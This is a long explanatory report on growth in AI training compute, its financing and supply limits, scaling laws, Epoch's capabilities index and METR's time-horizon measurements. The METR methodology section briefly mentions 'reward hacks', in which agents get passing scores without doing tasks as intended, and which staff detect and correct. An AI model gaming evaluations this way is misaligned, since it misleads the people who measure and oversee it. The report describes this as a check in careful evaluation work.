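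The largest training run Epoch AI lists was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the example. Leading developers now publish little about their runs, so other runs may well have been larger without outsiders knowing. Existing hardware can support larger runs. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. If all of that capacity were used to train one model for 90 days at 40% utilization, the run would use almost 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

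### Spending, better chips and longer runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The cost of training has grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because each dollar buys more computing. AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the growth in compute.

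Part of the extra cost comes from keeping the chips busy for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Spending per day of training must then have grown about 2.5-fold, which gives a three-way split:

2.5 (spending per day) × 1.4 (length of run) × 1.49 (performance per dollar) ≈ 5.2

Higher daily spending accounts for a little over half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply. This split is rough because the three rates cover different periods and different sets of models.

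Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training compute since 2018 into physical factors. The number of chips in a run rose 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Utilization improved by perhaps 10% a year, but Epoch left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models. In both analyses, developers got most of the growth by using more chips for longer, and less of it from faster chips.

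Developers cannot keep increasing training compute by lengthening runs for much longer. A developer that starts a very long run is committed to today's methods and mostly to today's chips, while a rival that waits a few months can start with better ones and finish first. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are therefore a poor choice, and that frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stays constant and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by spending more on chips.

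### When the largest developers run out of spare chips

Frontier training can't outgrow the world's chip supply indefinitely. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a jump of roughly 6-fold in 2023. Developers have increased their computing power faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

Epoch AI illustrates how soon this could end. In its example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. To sustain 4-fold growth, companies would then have to more than double their capital spending every year, even with better chips. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, three doublings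 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world GDP. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

Computing power would grow much more slowly if capex levelled off as analysts forecast. With flat capex and chips improving at the recent rate, each year's purchases would add about 1.5 times as much computing power as the previous year's, and the total stock would keep rising for years. Anyone who extends the 5-fold trend to 2030 is therefore assuming either that analysts are badly wrong about spending or that a few developers will use most of the world's chips.

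### Who will pay

Even the richest technology companies are nearing the point where they can't pay for this growth out of their current income. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, was growing by 23%. It projected that capital spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter.

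At some companies, capex exceeded operating cash flow sooner than Epoch expected. The trend put this crossover in early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta, but both had negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) in the third quarter of 2026, as did Amazon. Over 12 months, the four largest spenders together still had $62 billion left after capex, down from $209 billion a year earlier. A single quarter can be misleading, because Alphabet's figure of minus $9.1 billion also reflected a European fine and a large payment for inventory.

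Alphabet reported a profit of $26.2 billion for the same quarter. The two figures are compatible because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. A $60 server that lasts six years reduces profit by $10 a year, but the company pays all $60 upfront. Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

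Younger companies depend more on lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) tracks nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and must cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. The main part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion, which lacks Broadcom's protection and is repaid last, pays 8.5%.

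Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the program, and it still found lenders. Anthropic may not be typical, however, because few companies have ever grown so fast. OpenAI lost $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Guarantees from suppliers also concentrate the risk, because if demand for AI collapsed, Broadcom would have to pay investors just as its own sales fell.

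The Information held a panel where executives from three companies that rent out AI chips discussed the same question, and it described capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck. These companies have weaker credit than Google or Broadcom, so each view may be right for a different group of borrowers.

Shareholders can also object. Alphabet's stock had its worst trading day ever after the company's October results, falling almost 13% although cloud revenue had more than doubled. Alphabet kept its spending plans despite the drop, which *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) attributes partly to slowing growth in search.

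### Chips, electricity and places to build

Computing power was still in short supply in late 2026. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". According to Epoch AI, the price of an hour of chip time rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, although computing normally gets cheaper.

Memory is one cause of the shortage. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and sits beside the processor. A factory joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI identified memory and packaging as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. The processors themselves were not in short supply. The investment bank Jefferies points out that only three suppliers worldwide make this kind of memory, which gives them great power over prices (*AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash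 Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power*, 2026). When memory prices rise, some of the growth in capex covers the increase and doesn't buy more computing power.

Supply is still growing quickly. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI sees some signs that worldwide growth has slowed further since 2024, but these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

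Supplying electricity becomes harder as individual sites grow. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The power needs of the leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year. At that rate, the largest one in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, according to an Epoch projection quoted by Human Progress. That would supply about nine million homes, and few places can deliver that much power to a single site. Developers can avoid part of the problem by spreading a training run over several sites, if they can move data between them fast enough.

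Data centers take time to build even when the money is available. Epoch estimates about two years for a gigawatt-scale one, so projects that start at the end of 2026 will mostly add computing power from late 2028. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 capital spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had arranged to use.

Local opposition can add to the delays, and in November 2026 it reached the ballot in parts of the United States. Opponents commonly object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. A developer can go to another town but can't easily replace a site that already has permits and a large grid connection. Local resistance will probably make construction slower and more expensive without limiting how much is built nationally, unless whole states restrict data centers.

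None of these obstacles looks likely to stop growth in 2027, because so much capacity is already on order or under construction. Growth beyond 2028 depends on decisions that companies and lenders have yet to make.

### Whether investment is evidence

Enthusiasts often cite the size of this spending as a sign that much more capable AI is near, arguing that companies would hardly spend $700 billion a year on something they didn't believe in. Skeptics answer that investment shows only what investors expect. Investors have been wrong together before, most famously about internet companies in the late 1990s. According to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, Goldman Sachs analysts calculated in early 2026 that capital spending would consume about 92% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, a higher share than during the dot-com boom.

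The skeptics are right that investment adds little independent evidence. Many investors base their expectations on what AI companies tell them, so counting both the companies' forecasts and the resulting investment would count the same opinion twice. The money may not even reflect a belief in broad autonomy, since revenue from cloud customers, advertising and ordinary office software could justify much of it. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they present their results, and his October count for Amazon and Alphabet was zero.

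Revenue is somewhat better evidence, because customers pay for what a product does now. Anthropic's sales grew about twelvefold in a year, and Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each paid it at least $100,000 over 12 months. These sales show that many businesses find current agents useful, or hope to, but not that future agents will handle much longer and more varied work.

But investment also contributes to AI progress by buying compute. Chips run just as fast, and training runs produce just as good a model, even if the investors who paid for them had poor judgment. The forecast therefore depends more on how much compute the money buys, and for how long, than on whether the investors are right. If they lost faith, the existing data centers would still be there, and new owners might rent them out cheaply.

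A crash would still slow the growth of computing power considerably. Internet companies of the 1990s left behind fiber-optic cable that stayed useful for decades, whereas AI servers last about six years. Developers that depend on new capital would have to cut their largest training runs first, because research, unlike serving paying customers, doesn't bring in cash. Because a data center takes about two years to build, much of the slowdown would come only a year or two after the money stopped.

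## From computing power to capability

How much a slowdown in chips would matter depends on how much extra computing power improves a model. In pretraining, a model's prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve as developers add compute. Developers can measure this curve on small models and extend it fairly precisely to large ones. It is much harder to forecast what useful work a model with smaller errors will be able to do. Since 2024, developers have also relied heavily on other methods, such as rewarding models for solving problems and letting them compute for longer before they answer.

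### Scaling laws

Researchers measure prediction error as "loss". For each token in a text, they take the probability the model gave to the token that came next and calculate its negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these values. A model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach zero on ordinary text, because people can continue most sentences in many ways.

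A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as compute grows:

loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor represents the unpredictability of the text itself. Researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to real training runs. Suppose the floor is 1.70, b is 0.15 and a model's loss is 1.95, which is 0.25 above the floor. Ten times as much compute multiplies this gap by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, so the loss falls to about 1.88. A hundred times as much compute halves the original gap, so the loss falls to about 1.83. Training compute has recently grown 5-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years.

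In this example, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. A small change in the average over all tokens can include large changes in a few of them. Most tokens in a worked calculation are routine, and only a few depend on getting the arithmetic right. Lower loss therefore does not by itself show which tasks a model can do, so someone has to test the model on them.

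Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss fell as a power law with model size, data and compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers with more compute to use most of it for a bigger model and only a little for more data.

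Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their formula treats the two separately:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / parameters^0.34 + 411 / tokens^0.28

DeepMind tested whether a smaller model trained on more data would perform better for the same compute. It trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's formula for estimating loss from model size and training data predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.94) than for Gopher (1.99), and Chinchilla also did better on most of the tasks tested.

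Researchers at Epoch AI later found errors in the constants of this formula, though their own fit supported roughly the same 20-to-1 ratio. Developers now often exceed that ratio on purpose. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run for millions of users.

### Better algorithms and effective compute

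Each scaling law describes one recipe of algorithms and data. Effective compute also counts the FLOP that a better recipe saves:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is measured relative to a reference year. If this year's recipe needs a sixth of the FLOP that last year's needed for the same result, its efficiency is 6. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so a developer whose chips deliver 1.49 times as much computing per dollar and whose algorithms are 6 times as efficient gets about 9 times as much effective compute for the same money. If the developer also spends enough to increase training compute 5-fold, effective compute grows 30-fold.

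The 6-fold annual gain is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a capability score based on many benchmarks and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used a single recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

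This estimate is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply annual gains of 5-fold and 4-fold, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the last figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no gain to 50-fold, so effective compute at the frontier could be growing from 5-fold to 250-fold a year.

The gain also depends on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. The design might make a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 FLOP 4 times as efficient. A company that measures the gain after enlarging its training runs will therefore attribute to the algorithm a gain that comes partly from scale.

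Even so, the formula gives a rough estimate of how much a chip shortage would slow progress. When training compute grows 5-fold a year, it adds about 0.27 to the capability score each year, and algorithms add 0.30. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the computing power of newly sold chips has grown, it would add 0.15 and total progress would be about a fifth slower. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

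### Learning from tasks that a computer can check

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text as its writers did, while reinforcement learning can reward any method that works, including one that is not in the training data.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first showing it any worked solutions. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was right. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its responses also became much longer, and it began to check its own work, although nobody had instructed it to.

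Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, because if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. It can also use a lot of compute for little information. In pretraining, a model is corrected on every token, whereas an agent may work for hours on a software task and receive a single score at the end. Developers therefore need many tasks of suitable difficulty, each with a reliable automatic check.

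### More computation for each answer

This training produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 10^16 FLOP. The 6 × 10^24 FLOP that trained the example model in the first section would be enough for 600 million such answers.

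A developer can also run several attempts and choose among them. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the AIME score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%. Voting works for problems with a single numerical answer, and developers can use tests to choose among computer programs. Running more attempts helps much less without a reliable way to recognize the best one.

Better agent software can raise performance even when the model stays the same. In *SWE-agent* (2024), John Yang and colleagues at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on real problem reports from software projects. When the model received the relevant files and had to write a fix in one go, it solved 1.3% of the problems. With software that let it search the code, edit files and run tests, it solved 12.5%.

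These methods are now hard to separate, because developers use reinforcement learning to train models inside the agent software the models will later use. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer computation and agent software were all still producing gains. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the supply of hardware for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. The first figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

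### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It can't distinguish between models once they all score close to 100%, which often happens within a year or two. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks of different difficulty. Models don't all have to take every benchmark. If some models took both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is, and Epoch can then compare a model that took only the easy one with a model that took only the hard one.

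Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model's capability to its score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places the other models relative to them.

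How much a gain in ECI points raises a benchmark score depends partly on the benchmark's slope. ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 154 should score about 86% on ARC-AGI and 67% on WeirdML.

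Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch calculates the scores without using release dates or training compute, so the steady rise isn't built into the index. The trend line, which Epoch fitted to models released up to June 2026, reaches about 168 in early November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out that month. This put it about five months ahead of the trend, but they cautioned that it was only one data point.

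The acceleration looks real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures. An earlier test by Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, but this is weaker evidence because the test also wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration happened mainly at OpenAI, and that a similar one at Anthropic in late 2025 may have had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning.

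A single score also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Yet the overall score has so far risen closely with time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete. In a straight-line fit, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons.

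### The falling cost of a given score

Once one model reaches a given benchmark score, others soon reach it for much less money. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for instance, OpenAI's newly released o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at an average of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

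The price decline is fastest at first, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Prices also fall faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold).

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, while an earlier analysis by Epoch AI found anything from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score. All of these figures measure what customers pay to use a model, not the cost of training it. The economist Nils Lehr commented on Roodman and Bye's article that prices may partly reflect investor subsidies. Another reader pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and these probably don't get cheaper nearly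 as fast.

### Whether returns are diminishing

Critics of the forecast argue that each further gain in capability will require more resources than the last. For pretraining, this follows from scaling laws, in which each equal reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before. Progress has been steady because spending and efficiency have grown exponentially. Critics and supporters of the forecast disagree about how long that growth can continue and whether the gains extend to work that is hard to score.

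Data could run short first. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a pretraining run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the total compute used to train Grok 4, would need about 41 trillion tokens. The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens. If compute kept growing 5-fold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs would need that entire stock by about the end of 2027.

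Developers can postpone this shortage. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that a model can train on the same text about four times with almost no loss of benefit. That would add nearly two years to the estimate. Reinforcement learning needs problems and automatic checks more than new text, so the shortage may hardly affect programming or mathematics. For skills that can't be checked automatically, human examples remain important and hard to replace.

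The best performance may stay expensive if harder problems need more reasoning, according to an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord summarized in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all users, but long reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. *The Price of Progress* supports part of this argument, finding that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or increased even though any given level of performance has become cheaper.

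Falling prices are a good answer to Ord's worry that high costs will last, though they don't make the next advance cheaper to achieve. If an agent could do a new kind of work for $1,000 per task, a 13-fold annual decline would bring the price to about $77 after one year and $6 after two. High costs at the frontier would then delay widespread use by a year or two, and would prevent it only if the first version were too expensive to build.

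The recent acceleration could also be temporary. Matheus Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, suggested that companies are rapidly scaling up expensive methods that started from a very low base. Suppose reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pretraining, and that ratio grew tenfold each year. After two years it would use as much as pretraining, and after that it could grow quickly only if total compute did too. Index growth might then fall back toward its earlier rate. This had not happened by November 2026, but companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell how close this limit is.

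The most important objection for autonomy is that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to check. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning and leave out much economically useful work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes growing doubts about benchmarks' reliability. Because developers train models on tasks that a computer can score, an index made mostly of such tasks will probably rise faster than the models' general usefulness.

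Mathematics provides the best evidence that the gains are more than test-taking skill. According to Todd, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of open problems, which had no known answers to memorize. These results show that models do more than repeat their training data, but mathematics is also the field where answers are easiest to check.

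The evidence from less tidy work is weaker. The two models at the top of the ECI in November were among the six that fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees. The difficulty of checking such work may not fully explain this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggled to improve through repeated attempts at a complex board game. A game has fixed rules and a clear result, so the problem there seems to be learning from experience, which an agent would need to do in any long and unfamiliar job.

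## Measuring how long a task AI can complete alone

An index score shows which of two models is better, but not what either could do in a working day. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead measures a model's time horizon. This is usually the length of task that the model completes in about half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR first published time horizons in March 2025, and its chart of them is probably the best-known evidence that AI autonomy is growing exponentially.

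### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR begins by choosing tasks. The 228 it used for most of 2026 come from three sets: short computer tasks, software engineering problems called HCAST, and machine learning research problems called RE-Bench. A short task might be to look up a fact, and a longer one to train a program that sorts data into categories. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task must also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task, since each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

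METR pays software engineers and other specialists, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

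Next, METR connects the model to a harness, adjusts the setup on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each real task. Earlier rounds used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Staff then look for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and correct the scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

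The last step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%. Epoch AI uses the same kind of curve for its capabilities index, but with an estimated difficulty instead of the logarithm of human time. The formula does not include release dates, so the exponential growth in horizons comes from the data.

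### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR's August 2025 results for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. These two numbers are enough to calculate β. For the formula to give 80%, the expression inside σ must equal ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. So:

β × log₂(137 / 25) = 1.39
β × 2.45 = 1.39
β ≈ 0.57

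Each doubling of task length therefore divides GPT-5's odds of success by e^0.57, or about 1.8. The curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Because success changes slowly with length, a task must be much shorter for GPT-5's chance to rise from 50% to 80%. If the slope were steeper, with β at 2, the 80% horizon would be about 85 minutes.

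The slope is gentle partly because the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI. Some one-hour tasks are easy for GPT-5 and others are beyond it, and a curve that averages over both can't be steep. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more generally. If every run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, a model's repeated runs on a task would all have had the same outcome about 60% of the time. The observed figure was 83%.

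GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and a few more attempts at those would probably have failed too. This limits what a user can gain by rerunning a failed job. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time.

If an agent had a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each stretch of work, its success rate would halve every time the task grew by the length of its 50% horizon, and GPT-5's 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes. The measured figure is 25 minutes, well short of this, so METR's curve does not translate directly into a constant rate of failure per hour. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's kind of curve with the constant-rate kind on a collection of mathematics problems and found that they ranked models in much the same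 way. It concluded that METR's method describes results well but does not explain how an agent's reasoning breaks down. An eight-hour task may be harder from the first minute than a one-hour task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) similarly notes that researchers would have to test whether the early stretches of long and short tasks are comparable.

### Horizons from 2025 to May 2026

In the March 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, in which each doubling would take less time than the last. METR did not fit an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it saw no sign of a slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so the data can't show where growth might stop.

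Progress then seemed to speed up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time had fallen from around 210 days historically to around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed in November with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which METR described as an on-trend improvement over GPT-5.

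METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, updated the measurements by expanding the collection from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The new results gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The old tasks had given 165 days for the same period.

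Part of this apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version of GPT-4, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The old and new task sets share 155 tasks, so the new one is not an independent check on the old one.

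The choice of starting year matters even more. METR's doubling time is 196 days since 2019 (using the old results for the earliest models), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which means growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The 89-day figure best describes current methods, but it is based on the fewest models and the shortest period.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
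|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

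The first five rows are METR's January 2026 estimates, from before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that March. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who advised against taking the 12 hours literally. The top of the estimate's interval is more than 12 times the bottom, because the model could solve nearly all of the test's tasks. Of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. When a model fails at so few tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on those few.

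By May the task collection could no longer measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Longer tasks and tests of judgment

On November 20, 2026, METR published a replacement set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tests public models on skills that matter for AI research and development. The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold a year.

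Some news reports compared this with a doubling time of four months on METR's "original" chart. Four months is close to the January 2026 estimate for models since 2023. The original paper gave seven months, but that figure and the November one cover different tasks and periods.

METR also tested judgment, using work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, an ordinary part of its own research that requires finding a question worth asking and a way to answer it. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

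The designs had improved, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently a design can come close to METR's minimum standard, or just pass it, and still be useless to the staff. Faisal wrote that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, so it is safer to read the newer rating as borderline than as a clear pass.

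Models can complete week-long programming tasks but design evaluations poorly. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this gap, since no computer can check a choice of research direction. But the judgment tests can't show whether the gap is closing. A change from "clearly below" to "borderline" within a year could mean fast or slow progress, depending on how far below the bar the earlier models were. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often doubted predictions of rapid change, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

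### Running time and reliability

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete. METR has had to explain this repeatedly, because many people take a 16-hour horizon to mean that an agent can work unattended for 16 hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up fewer things. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might therefore finish a task of that difficulty in two or three hours. Conversely, an agent that runs all night may be repeating simple work. Both measures are relevant to supervision, since running time indicates how long a person might leave the agent alone and the horizon indicates how demanding the work could be.

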